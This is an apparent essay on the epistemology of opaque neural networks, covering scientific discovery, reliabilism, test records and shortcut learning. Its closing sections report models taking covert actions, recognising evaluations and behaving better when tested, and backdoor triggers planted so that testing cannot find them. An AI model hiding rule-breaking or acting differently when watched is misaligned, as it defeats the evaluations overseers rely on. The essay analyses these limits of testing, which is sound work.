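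It would also be hard to tell that the phone had inserted craters by comparing the photograph with the Moon. The Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so the inserted craters will usually be in the right places. But even an accurate picture can be poor evidence of what was in front of the camera. If a meteorite made a large new crater tomorrow, the photograph might well leave it out.

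### What the hole leaves out

A defender can give up the word "dark" and argue instead that the room produces a picture by excluding light. Light from the whole scene falls on the outside of the room, and the wall stops nearly all of it. Without the wall, the screen would receive far more light but show no picture, because every point on it would get light from every part of the scene. With the 3 mm hole, a point in the middle of the Sun's picture receives light from only about 1 per cent of the Sun's disc.

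Neural networks exclude a great deal as well. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. A classifier that assigns it one of 1,000 labels reduces them to a choice that fits in 10 bits. Pasquinelli and Joler say that deep networks filter information so heavily that nobody can run their reasoning backwards. *A Filter Theory of Photography* (Blom and Fuller, 2024) treats photography itself as filtering, and filters as central to how neural networks produce images. If this is right, being unable to recover the photograph from the label is not a defect, because classifying an image requires discarding information.

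This is the best version of the comparison, and it shows that both devices must lose some information to work. But a person can know exactly what a device leaves out, even when it leaves out almost everything, as Kepler's theory makes possible for the camera obscura. In a network, training determines which differences between inputs affect the output, and nobody writes those differences down. The refused applicant does not mind that the bank's network ignores most facts about him, but he wants to know whether it ignored his address.

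Many current systems add information as well as excluding it. Jasper van Loenen's *Black Box Camera*, an artwork whose title plays on the two meanings, looks like an instant camera. When someone presses the button, it takes a photograph, uses one model to write a caption for it, sends the caption to an image generator, and prints the resulting picture. Everything about the scene that doesn't fit into the caption is lost. The generator fills the print with detail drawn from what it learned in training, whereas the hole in a camera obscura adds only blur.

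The camera obscura also bears on the claim that people must accept opacity to get powerful models. Without a lens, a smaller hole gives a sharper but dimmer picture. Della Porta found that a lens in the hole made everything clearer, and a lens can form a sharp picture through an opening much wider than a pinhole. The trade-off between sharpness and brightness came from one way of building the device. Nobody knows whether neural networks can be built in a way that avoids the trade-off between power and opacity. OpenAI's sparse models are easier to read, but they need too much computing to solve the problem yet.

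Understanding an instrument is not always enough to interpret what it shows correctly, either. In May 1607, three years after he published his theory, Kepler saw a small dark spot on the Sun's image in a camera obscura. Although he knew how the hole and the screen had produced the image, he mistook the spot, which was a sunspot, for Mercury passing in front of the Sun.

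## Can scientists learn about the world from a model they do not understand?

Kepler mistook a sunspot for Mercury even though he understood the camera obscura he was using. Scientists who work with neural networks usually have to interpret results from an instrument they do not understand, and philosophers disagree about how much they can learn that way. The answer depends partly on whether the scientists want a hint about where to look or an explanation of what they find.

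### From a hint to a theorem

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm as long as a network only suggests what to investigate. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. For example, a chemist who gets a hypothesis from a dream only has to defend the hypothesis.

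His main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, while others, such as a whole number called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians had imagined a connection between the two kinds, but their ideas were too vague to prove. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right for about 78 per cent of the knots held back for testing, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the two kinds of invariant were probably connected.

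They then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each geometric invariant. Three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a number λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. If λ is 16 and μ is 1 + i, for example, λ/μ is 8 − 8i and the slope is 8. They conjectured that the slope is roughly twice the signature, which for this knot would be about 4. Their first version was false, and they found it out by constructing knots that broke it. The corrected version is a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the type called hyperbolic,

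|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network had been right only 40 per cent of the time.

Duede's other case is a network that DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict which places near a large earthquake would have aftershocks. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network assigned the higher risk to the right place 85 per cent of the time. The best existing theory did so about 58 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the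 variation in its predictions. Geophysicists can test a theory that uses these quantities without consulting the network again. In 2019 Mignan and Broccardo found that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted the aftershocks as well as the network had, so this accuracy did not require an opaque model.

One could object that measuring which inputs mattered was already a way of interpreting the knot network. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. He is right that the proof depends on neither method. But learning which inputs a network relies on makes it less opaque, whichever method is used, and it is what the refused loan applicant wants to know. In both of Duede's cases, scientists got from a prediction to a usable idea by finding out what the network was responding to, without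 having to explain the rest of its workings.

The argument also applies only when someone can supply the justification by other means. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's outputs as findings or base high-stakes decisions on them.

### Is the problem opacity or a missing link?

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model can help scientists understand a phenomenon. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent.

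She begins with a model that is easy to understand. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could make a city segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. With eight neighbours, a coin moves if two of them match it (25 per cent) and stays if three do (37.5 per cent). The board ends up segregated, even though the rule doesn't require most of a coin's neighbours to match it.

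The model shows how segregation could arise. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of a real city needs evidence that its residents move for the reasons the model assumes, and researchers found limited evidence of this only many years later. If they had found that discrimination caused all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, however transparent it was. However, nobody has to know which coin moved when, or which programming language a later version used, to learn from the model.

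Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Input | Evidence for the link |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Melanoma classifier | Photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| Deep Patient | Medical records | Mixed: the causes of many of the diseases are uncertain |
| Sexual orientation classifier | Photographs from dating sites | Very weak |

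Deep Patient's developers trained the neural network on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested whether it could predict 78 medical problems. It predicted schizophrenia well, which doctors find hard to do, but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients are tested doesn't distinguish those who will develop it. If so, the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

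The third network compared photographs of two people, one gay and one straight. With five pictures of each person, it labelled them correctly for 91 per cent of the pairs of men and 83 per cent of the pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network was also responding to grooming, among other things, which such hormones do not explain.

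Sullivan concludes that since the three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help us understand, something other than opacity must account for the difference. That follows, but it doesn't show that opacity has no effect of its own. Making any of the networks less opaque might still help us understand more. Opacity can also be the reason a link is uncertain. People could criticise the hormone argument because they knew something about which features the network used.

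Sullivan agrees that someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs can understand very little through it. She relies on indirect tests such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. These can reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She therefore claims that scientists can tolerate a good deal of opacity once they know roughly what a model responds to.

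### Does the network contain an explanation?

Räz and Beisbart objected that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations of what her networks predict. For example, the melanoma classifier may help a doctor explain why she should remove a mole, but not why the mole became cancerous.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, develops the objection. Suppose a meteorologist trains a network on past weather, and it correctly predicts a storm. To understand why the storm occurs, Beisbart argues, she must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must also accept it, with some justification, and be able to work with it, for instance by inferring what would have happened if the air had been drier. All she has so far is an argument like this:

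1. At the start, the quantities X have the values x.
2. The later quantities Y depend on X in the way the network's function f specifies.
3. So Y will have the values y.

To explain the storm, the second premise would have to include something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. Programmers build the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, into a conventional weather simulation. The network may have learned something equivalent, but the meteorologist can't tell, so she has no explanation to accept or work with, even if the weights contain one.

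Stronger evidence that the predictions are right would not help Sullivan. A network could predict storms almost perfectly from barometer readings, and the correlation could be beyond doubt, but a falling needle still would not cause storms. Beisbart argues that link uncertainty can be low in this sense while scientists have no explanation at all. Sullivan could reply that she means a link to the actual causes, and what she writes about Schelling supports that reading. But to establish such a link, scientists must know which causes, if any, the network represents, and its opacity prevents them from knowing. Beisbart's point therefore holds whichever link she means.

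He accepts that scientists can learn more by running a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a machine learning model, though not a neural network, on climate data. It reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when its inputs included human influence, which suggests that human influence is at least part of the cause. Researchers could see this without examining the model's inner workings. However, the method can go wrong if the input they change merely accompanies the real cause. The other network, for example, would also predict a storm if researchers lowered the barometer reading, although the reading does not cause storms. To rule out such errors, researchers must already know a good deal about the causes involved.

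Scientists sometimes know what a network contains. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the team had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion.

### When the network stands in for a brain

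Neuroscientists often use an artificial neural network as a model of the brain, so they expect to learn something from its inner workings. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that they have to choose between models that predict neural activity accurately and models that help them understand it. She thinks that even if researchers could write out all the equations in a trained network, there would be too many for anyone to develop an intuitive sense of how the system behaves.

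Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is not the same as understanding a phenomenon with its help. They illustrate this with two imaginary researchers, and some numbers make the example easier to follow. Suppose five factors produce a behaviour y:

y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

Bob models y as f₁ + f₂ and understands his model completely. Alice has the right formula for y but always forgets the last term. If every factor is 10, then y is 27, and Bob predicts 20 while Alice predicts 26. If f₃ rises to 20, y becomes 34. Alice then predicts 33, but Bob still predicts 20 because his model leaves out f₃. So Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she knows more about the behaviour being modelled.

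This is a good answer to the claim that simple models always give more understanding. But Alice can read four of her five terms and knows that they correspond to real factors. A neuroscientist with a newly trained network has neither advantage. Crook and Kästner accept that she would have to interpret the network first, and that whether she then gains any understanding is an empirical question.

Kozachkov and colleagues tested whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help working memory. They trained networks with and without such a mechanism to hold items in memory. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the mechanism lost their abilities more gradually when connections were removed, and their activity was closer to that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The researchers did not need to interpret the networks' weights to learn this, because they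 had designed the feature they were varying. The result supports the hypothesis about the brain but does not prove it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, people and image-recognition networks can both identify objects, but people rely more on shape than on texture, while the networks have tended to do the opposite.

### Black holes and asteroids

Astronomers can rarely intervene in what they study, or visit it. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world into a virtual dish the size of the Earth. Because there are few telescopes, it samples only a fraction of the signal, and many different images fit the data. The collaboration reconstructs each image by several methods and trusts only the features on which the methods agree. For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, most of the reconstructions show a ring.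 The positions of the bright spots on the ring vary with the method, so the astronomers do not treat the spots as real.

Turning telescope data into an image of a black hole takes years. An image published in 2025 used data from 2021, and planned telescopes will produce far more data. Neural networks could speed up the work. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust opaque networks to help make these images, but only where other methods provide independent checks. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the networks explainable.

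They support this with a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. In that search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which researchers used to train a network. The network then picked out 2,487 further candidates from the whole archive, and scientists who examined them confirmed 1,701, or 68 per cent. The scientists didn't need to know how the network worked to check the images, but without that check, nearly a third of the new entries would have been trails that scientists could not confirm.

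Doboszewski and Elder find a more troublesome kind of opacity in ordinary simulations of the gas around Sagittarius A\*, which involve no machine learning. The collaboration tested these simulations against eleven facts drawn from observation, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault. Opacity matters little to them while the results agree with independent checks, but it becomes a serious problem when the results disagree and somebody has to find the fault.

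The problem can also spread. PRIMO, a machine learning method trained on simulations of this type, has produced a sharper image of another black hole, M87\*. If the simulations share a mistake, the image may contain it too. An astronomer who then compared the image with the simulations might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation of both.

### Protein shapes and chess concepts

A biologist who uses a shape predicted by AlphaFold2 to choose her next experiment is in the same position as the knot theorists. But there are more than 600 predicted structures for every one known from experiment, so for most proteins she has only the prediction. If she treats it as the protein's actual structure, she is using it as a finding, and Duede gives protein folding as an example of this use. Duede's argument about discovery doesn't settle whether a good test record can justify her belief, which is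 a question for reliabilism.

Sullivan's view fairly strongly supports the claim that scientists can learn about proteins from AlphaFold2, because experimental structures connect the model to real proteins. Beisbart's conditions are harder to meet, because a biologist can't learn from the predicted shape alone why the protein folds that way.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to teach people chess concepts found in the company's AlphaZero, an opaque network that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal values for concepts that seemed to be missing from human play, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. They then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, who each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, though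 such a small sample gives only a rough idea of how much others would gain. The grandmasters could learn from a network that nobody fully understands only because the researchers had first made part of it less opaque.

### An opaque author and a checkable proof

A mathematical result can be certain even if nobody understands how the machine that produced it works. Duede and Kevin Davey explain how in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They start with the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, which took more than a month. No human can check the whole calculation by hand.

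The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four-color theorem only as they know the result of an experiment, because they have to assume that the computer is reliable. Tyler Burge disagreed. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step, without first testing her memory. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, since it did exactly what they would have done, only faster.

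Duede and Davey side with Burge, but they argue that his defence doesn't extend to neural networks. Suppose a network had never been wrong about whether a graph could be coloured, and it classified all 1,834 cases as colourable. That would be strong evidence but not a proof, because nobody would know how the network had reached its answer.

Scientists can learn from a model they do not understand by checking what it produces. One example is the cap set problem, which concerns lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up, position by position, to multiples of 3. The largest known cap set had 496 members until researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that construct such sets, and one program produced a set of 512. For any two lists in the set, only one other list could complete a forbidden trio.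 A simple program can quickly look up that list for each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so researchers can check the set without knowing why the language model wrote the program that produced it.

The same approach works for proofs too long for anyone to read. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a separate program can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Mathematicians completely understand this proof-checker, though not the model. Duede and Davey conclude that mathematicians can then know the theorem as securely as Appel and Haken knew theirs.

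People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem they care about, since a proof-checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement. If the model writes a proof only in ordinary mathematical prose, people have to check it as slowly and carefully as any other new proof. The model's earlier successes are only a reason to think that checking it may be worthwhile.

A mathematician may also be certain from a checked proof that a theorem is true and have no idea why, much like the biologist with her protein. But the mathematician can study the proof line by line to learn more, whereas the biologist has only the predicted shape.

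### Ignoring the details on purpose

Scientists sometimes choose not to look inside a model. Cosmologists, for example, can train a network to imitate a slow simulation of how matter spread through the universe, then run the network many times to see which basic properties of the universe would produce what they observe. Helen Meskhidze argues that they can gain understanding this way. Doboszewski and Elder note that she distinguishes black boxes, which are objects, from black-boxing, a method in which scientists deliberately ignore details they think do not matter for their purpose.

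The method works here because the physics is in the simulation, which the cosmologists understand much better than they understand the network. If they doubt one of the network's results, they can run the simulation for that case and compare.

In a smaller example from Sullivan, a program can calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product (4, 12, 24, 24), or by setting up all the multiplications first and then working back through them. A climate scientist whose model includes this calculation has no reason to care which method the program uses. An engineer who wants to stop the program halfway and read off the result so far does care, because only the first method allows it. As with high-level programming languages, neither the scientist nor the engineer gains anything from being unable to find out which method is used.

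A stronger reason to think opacity is useful in itself is that networks can learn independently of human ideas, but this independence is still useful once researchers understand what a network has learned. For Crook and Kästner, the central strength of deep learning is that training can pick up patterns no researcher would have thought of. The same process leaves researchers unsure what the network has learned, but they benefit from not having to tell it what to look for. They lose nothing by finding out afterwards what it found, and the knot theorists got their theorem by doing so.

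Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, suggests that opacity may be a "feature, not a bug", because it emerges in complex systems generally, including brains. That may be a good reason to expect opacity in large networks, but it doesn't make opacity an advantage, just as neuroscientists don't benefit from brains being hard to understand.

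## Is a good test record enough to trust an opaque model?

When a biologist accepts AlphaFold2's prediction of a protein's shape, her only evidence is usually the network's record: its predictions have mostly been right when people could check them in the laboratory. Whether that record justifies her belief depends on how much it can show about cases that nobody has checked.

### Justified without an explanation

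Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer cannot explain the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the view in the 1970s, illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine will probably be followed by another, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck probably won't be.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to survey. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, they expect scientists to give reasons for thinking the simulation is reliable, and those reasons must come from methods that are themselves reliable. They admit that they cannot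 say where this chain of support ends.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. Another source, robustness analysis, tests whether differently built models agree. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other treated whole regions as evenly mixed. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the coarser one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be infected, which the researchers traced to the assumption of even mixing. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques and the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

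Some of this support is weaker for neural networks. The programmers of a simulation can check their code against equations they chose. A network's programmers can check that the code multiplies the weights correctly, but not that the weights are right. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they were all trained on the same data, since they may share a mistake. Trust in a network therefore has to depend more on comparing its outputs with known answers.

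Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Using more than 1,850 identity photographs, they reported an AUC of 0.954. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal, so guessing gives 0.5. Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, but that is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable, and points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also made accurate predictions while misdescribing how the planets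 move.

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested another problem, that the network had learned to detect smiles, which were more common in the photographs of people without convictions. The random labels could not have exposed this. They have no connection with smiles or with crime, so the accuracy would have fallen to chance whichever the network had learned to detect.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

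Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability that she sees no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, she can set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

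p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a test record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The probability that it is below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

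A thousand failures in a million uses might be acceptable in a program that recommends films. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the higher the moral stakes, the higher the success rate we should require before calling a process reliable. They discuss a rescue robot that police could send into a suspected bomb laboratory, where a wrong radiation reading could put many people in danger.

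Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the user and the system together have to be reliable. If the robot's display reads "door, 100%", a novice may believe it, while someone who knows its limitations will look again. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one. Testing the map only on solid objects would not reveal how often officers make this mistake. Since most users cannot assess such limitations themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to know the main design choices and the problems that the developers expect, so some transparency remains necessary.

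The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If a bank tests its network on 30 loan applications, each reworded in 100 ways, it has run 3,000 trials. But if the network treats all versions of an application alike, those trials count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. The same bound applies to self-employed applicants if they submitted only 30 of 3,000 different applications, however well the network did on the rest.

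### When the hospital changes

Developers usually test a network on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. This makes the test cases similar to the training cases, but both may differ from the cases the network is later used on.

A model that tests well on data like its training data can do worse on data from elsewhere. The classic example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

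The network had a way to score well without learning much about lungs. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the other two institutions. Consider a rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Mount Sinai supplied about 92 per cent of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80 per cent of those without. Given one image of each kind, the rule ranks them correctly with probability 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. In another 25 per cent of cases both images come from the same institution, and the rule can only guess. Its AUC is therefore about

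0.74 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

which is higher than the real network's score in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify which institution more than 99.9 per cent of the images came from, apparently helped by details such as the metal markers technicians place at the edge of the picture. When the researchers made pneumonia equally common at the two training institutions, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from those institutions. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score on test images from the training institutions rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The higher test score came from what is now known as shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that goes with the right answer only in the training data.

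Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone cannot justify trust in a deep network. One of his reasons is that training can produce many networks that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use. Another is that unusual cases are common in many fields, although each kind is rare, so a test set will miss many kinds. Suppose a network always fails on a kind of case that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test population. A test of 3,000 cases has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. If that kind later makes up 1 in 100 of the cases in use, the network will fail on them at ten times the bound of 1 in 1,000.

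Better testing can solve part of this problem, since a test in Indiana exposed the flaw in the X-ray network. But the developers need to know which differences between hospitals to test for, and the network's opacity makes that harder to judge.

### Instruments and experts

People trust a thermometer or a specialist without testing them each time. Duede concludes that neither kind of trust could extend to deep networks.

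Duede begins with instruments that work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, the electron frees others, and the cascade produces a detectable pulse. Users don't always need to understand the process. Astronomers in the seventeenth century relied on telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus without knowing about pH. Duede thinks they were justified in relying on these instruments because a stable physical process connected each instrument to what it measured, and careful tests could establish its limits.

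A simulation is a different kind of instrument because it follows a procedure that people devised from principles they understand. Duede thinks a deep network has neither advantage. It runs on physical hardware, but its reliability depends on the function it learned, and nobody knows what principles that function embodies or where they stop applying.

Whether we should trust experts depends on whether they have good reasons for their claims. A physicist can believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but somebody must be able to check the proof. Duede argues that even if deep networks had reasons for their outputs, we could not evaluate those reasons. Tools that estimate how the output would change with the input leave us to infer the reasons ourselves. He still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting deep networks, on new grounds that philosophers have yet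 to work out. He finds it promising that researchers now run experiments on the networks themselves.

The early telescope is an awkward example for this argument. A network whose weights no longer change is stable too, so it isn't obvious why careful testing was enough for Galileo's telescope but not for the network. The best answer is that test results for simple physical instruments carry over more safely to new cases. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will not be wildly wrong at 25, but a network can be right about one X-ray and wrong about another that looks the same to a doctor. Simple instruments are sometimes exceptions, as when Brahe's camera obscura misled him about the Moon.

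Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, doubts that experts are so different from networks. Researchers do not fully know how their own minds work, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Peters thinks science is trustworthy because of outside checks, such as replication, methodological training and reporting rules, and that developers and auditors could apply similar checks to networks. He also denies that people must fully understand something to be responsible for it. For example, parents usually have to pay for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often don't know why the child did it.

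This is a good reply to anyone who thinks opacity relieves developers of responsibility. It is less effective against Duede, because other people can check a mathematician's proof line by line even if she is quite wrong about how she came up with it. When a network outputs only "pneumonia", people can check only the diagnosis itself.

### Were older methods any clearer?

Scientists have long used instruments that they only partly understood. Boge points out that even manufacturers have a limited understanding of how their measuring instruments work, and rely partly on rules of thumb and practical experience. Many instruments also combine parts from different makers, and each interaction between parts adds uncertainty. A handful of parts can be enough to make an instrument opaque, so Boge attributes the opacity to the method of measurement and not just to complexity.

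Some simulations were opaque as well. According to Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that the inscrutability of neural networks need not make them useless for gaining knowledge, because physicists were already using Monte Carlo simulations that nobody could follow in practice. A Monte Carlo method finds an answer by repeated random sampling. To estimate π, for example, a program can scatter n random points over a square and multiply by four the share that falls inside the largest circle that fits. Nobody inspects 10,000 points one by one, but statistical theory gives the typical error:

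4√(q(1 − q)/n) ≈ 0.016

Here q is π/4, the probability that a point lands in the circle. A hundred times as many points would make the error ten times smaller.

These precedents show that people can justifiably rely on a process without following every step. But someone who estimates π this way knows the general rule and how the error shrinks. The user of a network has only the 3/n bound or a similar one, which applies only to cases like those in the test. Boge himself thinks that AI adds a new kind of opacity, since nobody knows what information a network has learned to extract from its data.

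Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains how this changes measurement. The designers of a traditional instrument decide in advance how it will turn a signal into a measurement, and technicians then calibrate it against known standards. When an instrument learns, its training data also help determine what it measures, so two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Users often have no access to those data. A hospital may adopt a network from a computer science group without knowing which patients' images the network learned from, and the hospital would need that information to anticipate a failure like the one in Indiana.

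Schliesser adds that the people and machines that check an opaque system may be opaque too. Governments introduced officials because a ruler could not survey a whole population, and then needed ways to monitor the officials. Someone who uses one opaque network to check another must likewise ask what makes the checker reliable, which lengthens the chain that Durán and Formanek could not finish. Schliesser expects human experts to become more valuable for this reason.

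### Constraints instead of a track record

In the unpublished paper *Imagine This*, Carter (2024) defends using opaque networks as evidence on grounds other than their test record, by comparing them with the imagination. Picturing a sofa with the right dimensions can justify a belief that it will fit through a doorway, but just daydreaming about it can't. Carter thinks suitable constraints can make an opaque network trustworthy in the same way.

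The main example is the physics-informed neural network, which developers train to respect known laws as well as the data. Suppose a network has to predict the temperature T of a cup of coffee. A simple law says that the coffee cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_room)

The developers can then train the network to make this quantity small:

average of (T − measured T)² + λ × average of (dT/dt + k(T − T_room))²

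The first term measures how far the predictions are from the data. The second measures how far they depart from the law, including at times without measurements, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The developers now have a reason, independent of past successes, to trust predictions between the measurements.

This works only for what the constraint covers, and a penalty reduces violations of the law but doesn't rule them out. Carter also claims that constrained networks are more transparent because developers can choose their weights. But the weights in the passage the paper quotes are settings like λ, which balance the terms of the loss. The weights inside the network are separate and remain as hard to interpret as before.

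Developers can sometimes build a constraint into a network's structure so that training can't break it. A bank could use this to guarantee that a higher income, with everything else equal, never raises an applicant's risk score. The guarantee would cover every possible applicant, which no test can do. But it wouldn't stop the network from using an applicant's address. And nobody has a comparable rule for recognising pneumonia or giving medical advice.

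### Tests that a model can recognise

The 3/n bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Language models may not, because a test scenario often contains clues that it is a test.

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, so some of the improvement might disappear outside the tests.

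Needham and colleagues measured the ability directly in the same year by asking models whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may be better at making this distinction.

A small change to the bound shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the remaining trials provide evidence about how it will behave in use, so the bound becomes

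p ≈ 3/((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 tests, a clean record gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and running more tests of the same kind will not produce one. Testers also don't know what share of the tests the model recognises, because it can recognise a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

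### What would inspection catch?

Looking inside a model is most useful when the model already has a fault that the test doesn't expose, because it shows researchers what else to test. Researchers who found that the pneumonia network's output depended on the metal markers could have suspected a shortcut before they had any images from Indiana. They could then have checked that suspicion by covering the markers and rerunning the network to see whether its answers changed.

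Inspection has a bigger advantage over testing if a model recognises tests, because it would also recognise more tests of the same kind. Researchers can suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, as in the experiments with the Jacobian lens, and see whether its behaviour changes. Inspection also has a bigger advantage when someone has deliberately planted a fault. If someone trained a bank's network to approve every application that contained a certain twelve-digit number, each random test would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including that number. An inspector might notice that part of the network responds to hardly anything else.

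In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. For one simple class of models, they showed that even full access to the weights would not help a tester find it.

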